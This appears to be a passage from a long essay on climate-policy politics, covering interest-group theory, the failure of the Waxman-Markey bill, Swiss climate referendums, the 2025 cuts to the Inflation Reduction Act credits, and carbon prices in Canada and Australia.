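The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified these cases in 1980. He called the first "entrepreneurial politics", because somebody, such as an environmental group, has to organise the many people who would each gain a little. He called the second "client politics", because a small group benefits at everyone else's expense. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale use Wilson's scheme to explain why fossil fuel companies had such an easy time until the mid-1990s. The companies received subsidies that the public hardly noticed, and environmentalists were almost alone in opposing them.

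Wilson treated the pattern of costs and benefits as fixed. Colgan and colleagues argue that it changes, because both climate change and climate policy alter what people's assets are worth. Owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields and cattle farms, are in conflict with owners of assets that warming threatens, such as beach houses and fisheries. Colgan and colleagues count skills as assets, so the first group includes a coal miner who would earn less installing solar panels. A law that shrinks the coal industry also shrinks its political power, which makes the next law easier to pass. Blocking the law has the opposite effect.

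Compromise gets harder when a policy could wipe out something that its owners can't replace. Colgan and colleagues call this "existential politics", and they cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. Owners of assets threatened by climate change have been slower to organise. In 2017 investors holding $22 trillion wrote a letter urging the G20 governments to support the Paris climate agreement, but this took much less money than a lobbying campaign.

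According to the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, Green has since concluded that carbon pricing caters to the owners of fossil assets, and she wants governments to create more owners of green assets.

The refinery example leaves out drivers, who would pay more for fuel. Each driver loses far less than the refiner, but the loss is easy to see, so the refiner's advertisements have a large and receptive audience. In France, drivers organised without an oil company's backing. The theory of concentrated costs therefore explains why companies fight carbon prices better than it explains why the public sometimes revolts against them.

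### Polluters on the left and the right

Parties of the left often can't pass climate laws even when they win elections. Matto Mildenberger, who later praised the Inflation Reduction Act as industrial policy, attributes this to the "double representation" of carbon polluters. Business associations speak for polluters in parties of the right, and industrial unions that fear for their members' jobs speak for them in parties of the left, according to Penguin Random House's summary of *Carbon Captured*, his book on climate politics in several countries.

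The same conflict splits each side's natural supporters. Coal miners and teachers may belong to the same labour movement but have different interests in a carbon tax. A steelmaker and a software company also have different interests in it. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) describes the result as coalitions too weak and scattered to pass anything. Senator Joe Manchin, the coal-state Democrat who removed the clean electricity programme from his own party's plan in 2021, illustrates Mildenberger's point.

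Leah Stokes studied a different kind of law, state rules that require power companies to use more renewable energy. She interviewed 108 people involved in energy policy and read thousands of pages of regulatory proceedings, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy*. She found that utilities helped reverse several of these laws. In Ohio they helped drive the repeal of a fairly modest clean energy standard, which lawmakers replaced with a bailout that benefited coal plants. Prosecutors later charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a bribery case over the bailout. Columbia's Earth Institute (2020) adds that Stokes also documented rollbacks in Texas, Kansas and Arizona, none of which led to criminal charges.

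Texas passed its law in 1999, despite being a major oil producer. Stokes explains such surprises by the "fog of enactment", the gap between what people expect a policy to do and what it does. Companies may let a law through because they underestimate it, then attack it once they know what it costs them.

None of these laws was a carbon tax, so a less visible instrument did not protect them from organised opponents. This evidence is useful because it separates the influence of interest groups from the unpopularity of taxes. But Stokes focused on states where the laws ran into trouble, so we can't infer from her cases how often utilities win. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a mostly favourable review, also describes her account as at times "a bit Manichean".

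### How the cap-and-trade bill passed the House and died in the Senate

The 2009 bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, grew out of the US Climate Action Partnership. This group of large companies and environmental organisations began serious talks on a shared plan in 2005 and 2006 and went public in January 2007. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives the fullest account of why the bill failed. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, had also studied the health reform that passed in the same period.

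The partnership reasoned that Republicans listen to business, so a plan with business support would attract Republican votes. The plan needed some of those votes because Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to vote no. In the House, 44 Democrats opposed the bill and eight Republicans supported it. The bill passed by seven votes, so it would have failed if four of those Republicans had voted no.

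The bill's supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate. Cap-and-trade bills co-sponsored by John McCain, a Republican, had won 43 votes there in 2003 and 38 in 2005. Several compromises collapsed before Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up in July 2010. By then no Republican senator would support any version.

Skocpol partly blames the supporters' strategy. Companies in the partnership could bargain for favourable terms while also belonging to trade associations that lobbied against the bill. Environmental groups had no second option, so they kept making concessions, for example on how many free permits polluters would get. The finished bill gave particular industries a great deal but contained little that an ordinary family could recognise as a benefit.

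Supporters did spend heavily on persuasion. One campaign, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertising and sent about 200 organisers to 28 states with the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". But its advertisements didn't explain how the bill would help anyone in particular. Opponents called the plan "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost families up to $3,100 a year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $175 per household in 2020. In a poll shortly before the House vote, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

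Skocpol contrasts this with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that raised $47 million to organise across the country for health reform. It agreed on its demands in advance and lobbied nearly all Democrats in Congress through their constituents. When Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, the coalition dropped its favourite demand, a public insurance plan, and kept pressing for a law. Climate campaigners had no comparable network, and by then several green groups opposed the proposed compromises.

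Her other explanation is that the Republican Party had moved. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat's score and the average Republican's grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010, while the parties' voters remained much closer. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in early 2009, then threatened to unseat Republicans who compromised. McCain faced a challenger from the right in his 2010 primary and did not back the bill.

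The party's shift seems the better explanation, and Skocpol's own evidence points that way. Health reform is an imperfect comparison because its supporters needed only Democratic votes, and after January 2010 they used budget reconciliation to finish the job with a simple majority. A cap-and-trade bill needed Republican votes to replace those of the coal-state Democrats it was bound to lose. A national movement might have firmed up support among wavering Democrats, but it could not have changed Ohio's or West Virginia's reliance on coal for electricity.

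Skocpol hoped a future bill would attract a movement by returning the money from carbon permits to citizens in equal payments. In the French survey, however, few respondents wanted such a plan once they knew its effect on fuel prices.

### How much did lobbying lower the bill's chances?

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman-Markey. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that the combined lobbying for and against the bill cut its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC).

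The researchers needed to know which companies expected to lose from the bill. Companies have reasons to exaggerate when asked, so the researchers used share prices and an online prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would pass. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains the method.

Suppose a betting contract pays $1 if the bill becomes law and trades at 50 cents, which means traders put the chance at about 50%. One morning a senator announces support, and the contract rises to 60 cents. That day, a coal company's shares fall by 1% more than the rest of the market. If a 10-point rise in the bill's chances costs the company 1% of its value, going from no chance to certainty would cost it about 10%. One day's movement could be a coincidence, so the researchers looked for a consistent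 relationship over time.

They then compared these expected gains and losses with official lobbying records. Companies with more at stake had spent more, and in total the expected winners had outspent the expected losers. But the statistical results suggested that the losers' lobbying had more effect per dollar.

The 13-point figure comes from a further step, a mathematical model of lobbying as a contest. Such models assume that a company keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying would bring it less than a dollar in expected benefit. The researchers could therefore use the spending of companies with different stakes to infer how effective those companies thought their lobbying was, and then calculate what the bill's chances would have been if nobody had lobbied.

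They also estimated that the 13-point fall in the bill's chances added $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that losing the bill altogether would add about $460 billion.

The finding that companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively supports the theory of concentrated costs. It is also more informative than a count of lobbying dollars, which would have suggested that the bill's supporters had the advantage. The 13-point estimate deserves less confidence because it depends on the model's assumptions about how companies decide what to spend, and on bets by people who may have known little about the Senate. The method also covers only publicly traded companies, which leaves out unions, privately owned firms such as Koch Industries, and the Tea Party.

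Even if the estimate is right, lobbying played a limited role, because the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing without it. The 13 points are a change in the bill's chance of passing, so they can't be compared with the few points that a good message adds to public support in a survey.

Meng and Rode think a better-designed bill could have survived. emLab says that giving free permits, a form of compensation, to carefully chosen companies would raise the chance of passage. In practice, that would mean giving more of them to the opponents whose lobbying does the most damage. Skocpol's advice is nearly the opposite, since she thought the bill already offered too much to companies and too little to voters. Both could be right about different obstacles, because permits might reduce a power company's opposition but wouldn't help a senator who feared a primary challenge.

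### Three votes in Switzerland

Swiss voters can overturn laws that parliament has passed and propose constitutional changes. They have voted on three major climate measures since 2021.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Raise levies on fossil fuels and add one on flights | Subsidise cleaner heating and industrial technology; set a net-zero target for 2050 | Create a public climate fund |
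| Scale | Up to 12 centimes on a litre of petrol; up to 120 francs on a flight | About 400 million francs a year at first | About 4 to 8 billion francs a year |
| Government's position | For | For | Against |
| Share voting yes | 48.4% | 59.1% | 29.3% |

The first two votes make a better comparison than most in this history. The government and most large parties supported both laws, and the right-wing Swiss People's Party led the opposition to both. A "yes" would have changed the law each time, so voters' caution about change, which helps explain Washington State's results, can't explain why the two Swiss results differed.

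Supporters' arguments changed less between the two campaigns than the policy instrument did. In both, they warned about the effects of warming and promised less dependence on imported oil and gas. The 2023 law began as parliament's answer to a citizens' proposal called the Glacier Initiative, and supporters campaigned heavily on melting glaciers. A subsidy law therefore won with a good deal of talk about climate damage, which someone relying on the popular lesson about jobs and danger would not expect.

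In 2021, opponents said the law would be expensive and achieve little. In 2023, they said replacing oil and gas would increase demand for electricity and raise its price. That was harder to argue because the 2023 law contained no new tax to campaign against. Oil importers and the car trade, which had campaigned against the levies, were much less prominent in 2023.

That last difference makes it hard to say whether the instrument won the vote directly, by sparing households a visible cost, or indirectly, by giving the oil industry less reason to oppose the law. Other things had also changed. The 2021 law shared a ballot with two proposals to restrict pesticides, which brought out many rural voters who also disliked fuel levies. By 2023, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas look risky. The 2023 law also left most of the hard decisions about how to reach net zero to later legislation.

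In March 2026 the Social Democrats and Greens asked Swiss voters to approve much more public spending, through a climate fund that would have spent 0.5% to 1% of national income every year (AFP's *Swiss vote down proposal for massive 'climate fund'* (2026)). The proposal's official title included the words "investing for prosperity, jobs and the environment" (the Swiss government's *Climate fund initiative* page), but 70.7% of voters rejected it. No canton voted in favour, and in Schwyz 84.5% were against (Keystone-SDA's *Climate fund initiative receives clear rebuff* (2026)).

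Public money and a promise of jobs were evidently not enough. The fund would have spent 10 to 20 times as much each year as the 2023 subsidies, and spending on that scale gives taxpayers a reason to ask who will pay. The theory of client politics assumes that they won't notice the cost. Swissinfo's *Climate is a concern in Switzerland but no longer a priority* reports that climate change is still one of the population's main worries but that most citizens don't want to invest more money in the transition.

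The defeat is still weaker evidence against subsidies than the margin suggests. Citizens' initiatives usually lose in Switzerland. Rinscheid (2026), in *After the rejection of the climate fund*, counts only 14 successes among the 113 put to a vote this century. The fund also lacked the broad party support that the 2023 law had, so the weaker coalition could explain its defeat about as well as the cost could.

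### Can a message bring groups into a coalition?

People who think that messages matter can reasonably reply that companies and unions don't arrive with fixed opinions about every bill, and that how campaigners describe a policy may affect who joins them. Colgan and colleagues partly agree. In their account, economic interests set the starting positions, and then culture, religion and party identity shape the contest. Their example is Bełchatów, a Polish coal town whose logo is an "on" button. Its residents would probably defend coal in the language of patriotism and local pride, even if wages were what they stood to lose.

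The best example of a message that attracted allies dates from 1986, when Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that environmentalists should stop being "relentlessly negative" and pursue growth and jobs alongside clean air. According to Skocpol, the article caught the attention of advisers to the first President Bush, who wanted a way to deal with acid rain. Krupp and an electricity executive then worked with the White House on a trading system for sulphur dioxide, which Congress adopted in 1990.

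Krupp was offering a new policy as well as a new description, because a trading system gave power companies more freedom than a rule about which equipment to install. His friendly language may have got him a meeting, but the companies had to comply with the law. He used much the same approach for Waxman-Markey two decades later, and it failed because business support no longer brought Republican votes.

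Messages also helped opponents of climate laws. Skocpol describes how conservative think tanks, funded by industry and ideological donors, published many books that cast doubt on climate science. In February 2007, Fox News began to present the science as a hoax. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming had risen from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007. Public concern then fell, before the recession and before Obama took office.

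She cites research by Robert Brulle and colleagues, who tracked public concern every three months and found that it followed what politicians said and how they voted. Extreme weather and science news had no significant effect. This suggests that persuasion can matter a great deal when a party and its media repeat the same message for years. Organised groups paid for much of that persuasion, which makes the effects of interests and messages harder to separate. The survey experiments tested a different process, in which people read a paragraph about jobs or disaster from someone they didn't know.

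### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The order of events is probably the most useful clue. If a union endorses a bill after lawmakers add wage rules, while the campaign's slogans stay the same, the bill's contents are the likely reason. If the union endorses it after a new slogan and no change to the text, the message is more likely to have mattered. Amendments, endorsements and lobbying reports are all dated, so researchers could check this across many bills. The cases in this history mostly suggest that the contents mattered more. Manchin rejected the inflation argument in 2021 and accepted a much smaller bill in 2022. BP fought Washington's carbon fee and then supported the cap-and-invest law, although supporters' arguments had changed little.

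Every House Democrat heard the same appeal to jobs in 2009. If that appeal had been decisive, Democrats from coal districts should have voted much like their colleagues. Coal districts also tend to lean right, so a fair test would compare districts that were about equally conservative but got their electricity from different sources.

For ballot measures, a campaign could send different leaflets to randomly chosen precincts and compare the results. If a leaflet about jobs added 3 points where opponents barely advertised and nothing where they advertised heavily, that would mean the message works but organised opponents can cancel its effect by advertising. If it added 3 points everywhere, campaigners would have been right to care about wording.

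Researchers would also need to ask voters what they expected to pay, because voters can reject a measure over a visible cost whatever lobbyists and campaigners do.

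## Did the promise of jobs and investment protect the law?

Most of the companies and unions that fight over a climate bill predate it, but a subsidy can create new ones. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a law's effect on interest groups and public opinion, which in turn affects later support for the law and opposition to it. Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that its tax credits would build a constituency strong enough to protect them. In July 2025, less than three years after the act passed, a Republican Congress cut the credits heavily. Many members whose districts had gained from the credits voted for the cuts.

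### Subsidise first, tax later

Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) summed up the theory in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*: "Green industrial policy builds support for carbon regulation". Grist explained at the time that subsidies benefit low-carbon companies and investors, who are well organised and can join a coalition for stronger measures.

Suppose a tax credit persuades a company to build a battery factory in a conservative district. The company wants the credit to continue, its workers want to keep their jobs, and the county wants the property tax. The district's representative now has a reason to defend the law, even if they don't care about the climate. The company may later favour a carbon price, because more expensive petrol would help sell electric cars. On this theory, a government that can't pass a carbon tax should start with subsidies and wait for the politics to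 change.

Most of the investment went to Republican districts, which makes the law a good test of this question. Kommenda, Osaka and Muyskens (2024), in *See How The Inflation Reduction Act Is Affecting Your Community*, found that districts that had favoured Donald Trump in 2020 received three times as much clean energy and manufacturing investment as those that leaned towards Biden. By June 2025, districts with Republican representatives had 61% of the announced projects, 72% of the jobs and 82% of the investment, according to figures from E2, a business group that campaigns for clean energy, cited in NationofChange's *Billions in clean energy projects canceled amid Republican tax bill* (2025).

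### Twenty-one signatures and no votes

At first the promise of jobs and investment seemed to protect the law. In summer 2024, 18 House Republicans publicly opposed repeal, according to Utility Dive. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chairman of the committee that drafts tax laws, asking him to change the credits only in "a targeted and pragmatic fashion". They wrote about jobs, household power bills and American "energy dominance", and did not mention the climate.

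On 1 May, 38 other House Republicans demanded full repeal. They complained of "parochial interests" and warned that keeping even one subsidy "opens the door to retaining all eight". In effect, they were worried about policy feedback. They also promised cheaper energy and greater national security, so the two groups used much the same arguments for opposite policies.

Investment in members' districts was correlated with which letter they signed. Only 10 of the 38 signers had projects in their districts funded through the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Investment was not similarly correlated with how members voted on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that contained the cuts.

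In mid-May four of the hardliners helped to block the bill in committee, and they let it through only after negotiating deeper cuts to the credits, Utility Dive reported. The House then passed it by 215 votes to 214. Fourteen of the credits' defenders had restated their support for the credits a week earlier. Any one of them could have defeated the bill by voting against it, but none did. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who had led the March letter, missed the vote and said he had fallen asleep, according to Evergreen Action. The Hill's *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits* points out that the final text was harsher than the version these members had warned about.

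The Senate approved its version by 51 votes to 50. Three Republicans voted no, but one of them, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, was objecting to cuts in food aid and in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). Three others had proposed an amendment on the energy credits and then voted for the bill, according to pv magazine. On 3 July the House gave final approval by 218 to 214, and Axios (2025) names only two Republican opponents, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick. Massie had signed the letter demanding full repeal of the credits. Neither had signed the March letter defending them, so all 21 Republicans who did sign it voted for the bill that cut the credits.

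Senator Joe Manchin had been in a similar position in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats needed his vote. He was able to reshape the whole plan because he was willing to let the bill fail. In 2025 the hardliners were willing to let the bill fail, and they got their deeper cuts. The credits' defenders wanted the rest of the bill, which extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts, and had said so in advance. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who signed the March letter, had seven projects and 4,462 promised jobs in his district. When a reporter asked how far he would go to protect the credits, he answered, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger (2025), in *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

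### What Congress cut and what it kept

The 2025 law treated the credits very differently from one another. The main changes, from two notes under the title Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), were these:

| What the 2022 act supported | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended the credits for cars bought after September 2025 |
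| Rooftop solar and home efficiency | Ended the credits after December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Kept the credits only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Required plants to start construction before 2028 instead of 2033 |
| Factories | Ended support sooner for wind parts and critical minerals; kept it for batteries and solar parts; added a credit for coal used in steelmaking |
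| Grid batteries, new nuclear and geothermal | Kept full credits for projects that start before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept the credit |
| Carbon capture | Kept the credit and raised it by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
| Biofuels | Extended the credit from 2027 to 2029 |

Congress also barred companies with certain links to countries such as China from many of the remaining credits.

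Buyers of electric cars lost the most, as the theory of concentrated benefits would predict. Ending the three vehicle credits saves the government about $190 billion through 2034, according to official estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Nearly 490,000 people had claimed the credit for a new electric car in 2023, averaging $6,709, but no organisation represented them and most would not buy another car for years. Companies that produce biofuels or capture carbon are far fewer and better organised, and their credits became more generous.

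But concentration can't explain why wind and solar developers did so badly. They are organised companies with a lot of money at stake, and Congress had subsidised them for decades before 2022. The difference seems to be which party each industry had allies in. Farm-state Republicans support biofuels, and carbon capture appeals to oil companies. The House bill gave nuclear power relief after Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked Congress to protect it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear*. Wind and solar had become symbols of what Trump calls the "green new scam".

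The factory credit is the best evidence that investment resulting from the 2022 act gave the law some protection. Congress created this credit in 2022, much of the resulting investment went to Republican districts, and about half of the expected spending survived. But battery factories lost a subsidy that had helped their customers buy electric cars, so keeping the credit only partly protected them.

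### Did voters notice?

Members of Congress might have been more willing to defend the credits if their voters had cared about them. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and compared people living near new clean energy projects with people living farther away in the same state.

Only 27% of Americans said they had seen a new project in their community in the past year. People living nearest to the projects were about 6 percentage points more likely to say so, but no more likely to think the Biden administration was responsible. The researchers could rule out an effect on that belief larger than about 7 points. Nationally, 49% gave their governor at least some credit and 41% gave some to Biden (DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*).

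The researchers collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors had commented on far more of them than the White House. Republican governors spoke about 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials, perhaps because they would need to work with both parties for decades. Even the Biden administration mentioned its 2021 infrastructure law, which some Republicans had supported, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act.

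Several studies looked for an effect of the investments on the 2024 election and found a tiny one or none. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* compared similar counties with and without announced investments and found a Democratic gain of 0.15 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), which also covered congressional and governors' races, found no consistent reward or punishment. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, found a slight gain for Kamala Harris near projects, but said it was far too small to change the result. Pike argues that such investment can win votes in places that have lost industry to foreign competition and also depend on fossil fuels, so the averages may hide some local gains.

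(The lack of punishment is worth something to a politician. Carbon taxes have cost governments a good deal more than nothing.)

Two battery plants show how a large local investment can produce little political support. For the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people around a Ford plant in Michigan and a Kentucky plant run by a joint venture between Ford and a Korean company. The Kentucky plant was supposed to create one job for every 22 residents of its county. Local leaders were enthusiastic, but they thought the state's money had mattered most and that federal cuts couldn't hurt a plant already under way. In December 2025 Ford announced that both plants would turn away from electric cars and that it would lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

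Timing was also a problem. Most of the Michigan plant's future workers had not been hired when the political fight over it began, and many did not live nearby, while people who disliked the look of the plant or feared pollution already lived there and could vote. In August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the project won seats on the local township board. The main exception was the leaders of the construction and electrical unions, who understood well that the federal law had helped their members. One said he had trouble persuading those members that Trump would take the benefits away.

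### Evidence that opinion did move

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for the theory. The Inflation Reduction Act offered larger credits in areas that depended on fossil fuel jobs and had unemployment at or above the national average. Balkir used a large annual survey of political attitudes to compare these areas with others that depended on fossil fuel jobs but had lower unemployment.

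Before the investment arrived, people in areas with larger credits and people in other areas were about equally likely to support a rule requiring their state to use a minimum amount of renewable energy. In 2023 and 2024, support rose by 5 points in the areas with larger credits relative to the others. Republicans accounted for most of the change, with a rise of about 10 points from 50%. Construction wages rose by about 7%, and support rose most among Republicans with family incomes of $20,000 to $60,000, which is consistent with better pay contributing to the change. Parents in both parties also became more supportive, possibly because wind and solar farms pay property taxes that fund schools.

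This doesn't contradict the finding about credit, because a voter can come to like wind farms without thanking Biden for them. The areas also differed in unemployment, so something else about their local economies might explain part of the change. Even if Balkir is right, the shift was not enough to change votes in Congress within three years.

The results give less support to the second half of the theory, in which subsidies prepare the way for a carbon price. People in areas with larger credits wanted more of them, but so far their support has not risen for new rules on carbon emissions or for stricter rules on air and water.

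### The industry fights back, late

Companies announced more than 1,000 large clean energy and factory projects between 2022 and 2024, worth about $357 billion, according to E2 (2026). From January 2025 to spring 2026 they announced fewer than 200, worth about $42 billion, and cancelled or shrank projects worth about $76 billion. E2 reported separately that Republican districts had lost more than $49 billion of this investment by the end of March 2026, and Democratic districts $16 billion.

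The repeal is not the only cause of the cancellations. Companies had already abandoned $34 billion of projects in 2024, when the credits were intact. E2 also counts announcements, some of which might never have led to a factory. But 2025 was much worse than any earlier year, and developers' rush to start building before the July 2026 deadline suggests the credits mattered to them.

The losses have provoked a stronger political response than the gains ever did. After the repeal, solar entrepreneurs and investors backed the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC, which is a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The group ran a "Revenge Tour" against Republicans who had attacked clean energy (Castilho, 2026, *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*). One target was Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who had signed the letter demanding full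 repeal. He lost his primary in August 2026 despite Trump's endorsement (Cama, 2026, *How solar donors helped take down a Trump-backed Republican*). After the November elections, Canary Media reported that most of the Republicans on the group's list had lost (*Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy's enemies in Congress*).

Heatmap News' *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* (2026) says the group is preparing for 2028. Its record may overstate its influence, because a campaign can choose opponents who were already vulnerable. Still, a Republican who considers cutting solar credits now faces an electoral risk that hardly existed in 2025.

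Some members of Congress want to restore the credits. In March 2026, 122 House Democrats backed an "Energy Bills Relief Act" that would do so (SEEC's *House Democrats Want Clean Energy Tax Credits Back* (2026)). In April, Fitzpatrick and three other Republicans introduced a narrower bill, the American Energy Dominance Act. Solar Builder's *House Republicans introduce renewable-focused American Energy Dominance Act* reports that they developed it with the building trades unions. Mike Lawler of New York, one of the four Republicans, had signed the March 2025 letter and then voted for the cuts.

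### Carbon prices that fell and carbon prices that lasted

A carbon price can also build a constituency if the government sends the money to households. Canada tried this nationally in 2019, when Justin Trudeau's government put a charge on fuels in provinces without an adequate carbon price and returned about 90% of the money, mostly as flat payments set by province and family size. By 2024 the charge was C$80 a tonne, or about 18 Canadian cents on a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year.

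Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues studied the effect in a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the charge. They also surveyed people in Switzerland, which returns part of its levy on heating fuels through discounts on health insurance. Many people in both countries did not know about the payments, and those who did tended to underestimate them. When the researchers told people how much their own household actually received, support rose modestly in Switzerland but may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's opinions of the payments depended more on party loyalty than on the amount.

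Canadians received the payments as deposits in their bank accounts, so the distrust of promises that probably affected French respondents can't be the whole explanation. Drivers see the price of petrol every week, but a deposit every three months is easy to forget or to attribute to something else.

The Conservatives campaigned for years to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau as Liberal leader, ended the consumer carbon charge from 1 April 2025, just before an election his party won. British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax on the same day, after nearly 17 years. The Dispatch's *Could a Pigouvian tax help solve climate change?* calls Canada's decision the most notable setback in two decades of carbon prices spreading around the world.

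Australia's carbon price did not last as long. A Labor government introduced it in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne and compensated households through tax cuts and higher benefits. Tony Abbott, the conservative leader, also used the slogan "axe the tax". He won the 2013 election on a promise to repeal the carbon price and did so in July 2014. He let households keep most of the compensation even though they no longer bore the cost. But the Senate refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that Labor had set up to finance green projects.

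Canada kept its carbon price for industry, and the EU's carbon market for power stations and heavy industry has run since 2005. In both systems, governments have spared industrial companies much of the cost. Suppose a cement plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, the government lets it emit 80,000 tonnes for free, and the price is $100 a tonne. The company pays $2 million instead of $10 million, but it still saves $100 for every tonne it cuts. Households see almost none of this. A company that has cut its emissions owns spare permits or credits that would become worthless if the government scrapped the system, so it has a reason to defend the carbon price. Meckling and colleagues expected this kind of feedback from subsidies.

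### Which features went with survival?

| | Cost that households could see | Years in force | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Yes | 2 | New government that had promised repeal | Repealed |
| Canada's consumer charge | Yes | 6 | The party that introduced it, before an election | Ended |
| Canada's industrial price | Very little | 6 | The same party | Kept |
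| EU carbon market for industry | Little | More than 20 | Many governments and the European Parliament | Kept |
| US clean energy credits of 2022 | None | 3 | New majority from the other party | Heavily cut |
| Washington State's cap-and-invest law | Yes | Under 2 | Voters | Kept |

The cleanest comparison is in Canada, where the same government dropped the consumer carbon price, which was visible to drivers, and kept the less visible industrial one, although both had been in force for about six years. Voters seem less likely to turn against a policy when they don't see what it costs them.

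Jobs and investment gave the US credits much less protection, because Congress needed savings to help pay for its tax cuts. Ending a subsidy saves money, while ending a carbon price loses revenue. Both the 2022 act and the 2025 law also went through budget reconciliation, so a bare majority was enough to pass the credits and to remove them.

More time might have helped the US credits, since many factories were still under construction in 2025 and their workers had not yet started. But British Columbia's tax had far longer to gain support, and that did not protect it. Time probably helps only if a policy gives people a benefit that they recognise and would fight to keep.

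Partisanship is the explanation that best fits the US and Australian cases. In each country, one party passed the law over its rival's opposition, and the rival attacked it after winning power. Washington State's law also had mainly Democratic support, but Democrats usually win there, and the law's defenders could point to bus services and bill credits that voters would lose if it were repealed.

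Arguing from jobs did not save the US clean-energy tax credits. Republicans who wanted to keep the credits argued only from jobs, energy bills and energy security, and still voted with their party. Nobody knows whether an argument from climate danger would have done worse. It might have given a few members a reason to hold out even when offered a tax cut, but probably not those who had left the climate out of their own letter.

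## What did subsidies buy compared with a carbon price?

Congress cut the clean-energy credits in 2025 partly to help pay for tax cuts. Whether that was a good bargain depends on how much carbon dioxide the credits would have prevented, and at what cost. In the best-known comparison, cutting power station emissions with the credits costs about five times as much per tonne as making the same cuts with a carbon price. But the comparison uses a modelled carbon price that Congress would not have passed.

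### Three ways to cost a tonne

Abatement is the gap between actual emissions and what they would have been without the policy. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been, so researchers estimate them. Before a law takes effect, they model the energy system with and without the law. Afterwards, they can compare places that have the policy with similar places that don't.

The cost of cutting emissions through subsidies is hard to measure, partly because some of the subsidised power would have been produced anyway. Suppose a government pays wind farms $30 for each megawatt-hour, roughly a month's electricity for an American home. Out of every 100 megawatt-hours it pays for, developers would have produced 60 without the subsidy. The other 40 replace coal and gas power that would have released 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The government therefore spends $3,000 to avoid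 24 tonnes, a fiscal cost of $125 a tonne.

Much of that money is a transfer. The $1,800 for the 60 megawatt-hours moves from taxpayers to wind farm owners, with no loss to society as a whole. The economic cost is only the extra labour and materials needed for the additional power. That power must cost more than the power it replaces, or developers would have produced it without the subsidy, but at most $30 a megawatt-hour more, or the subsidy wouldn't have covered the difference. If the average difference is $15, the economic cost is $600, or $25 a tonne.

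Raising the $3,000 through taxes also harms the economy by discouraging work and investment. If each dollar of tax does 20 cents of harm, that adds another $600 and brings the economic cost to $50 a tonne. The same subsidy can therefore cost $125, $50 or $25 a tonne, depending on how cost is defined.

A carbon price of $50 a tonne would give wind the same $30 advantage over this mix of coal and gas, and the government would collect money instead of spending it. A coal plant that emits a tonne per megawatt-hour would pay $50 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes would pay $20, so power companies would burn less coal even where nobody built a wind farm. Customers would also use less electricity because it would cost more, whereas a subsidy makes electricity cheaper and encourages people to use more.

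### What models expected from the Inflation Reduction Act

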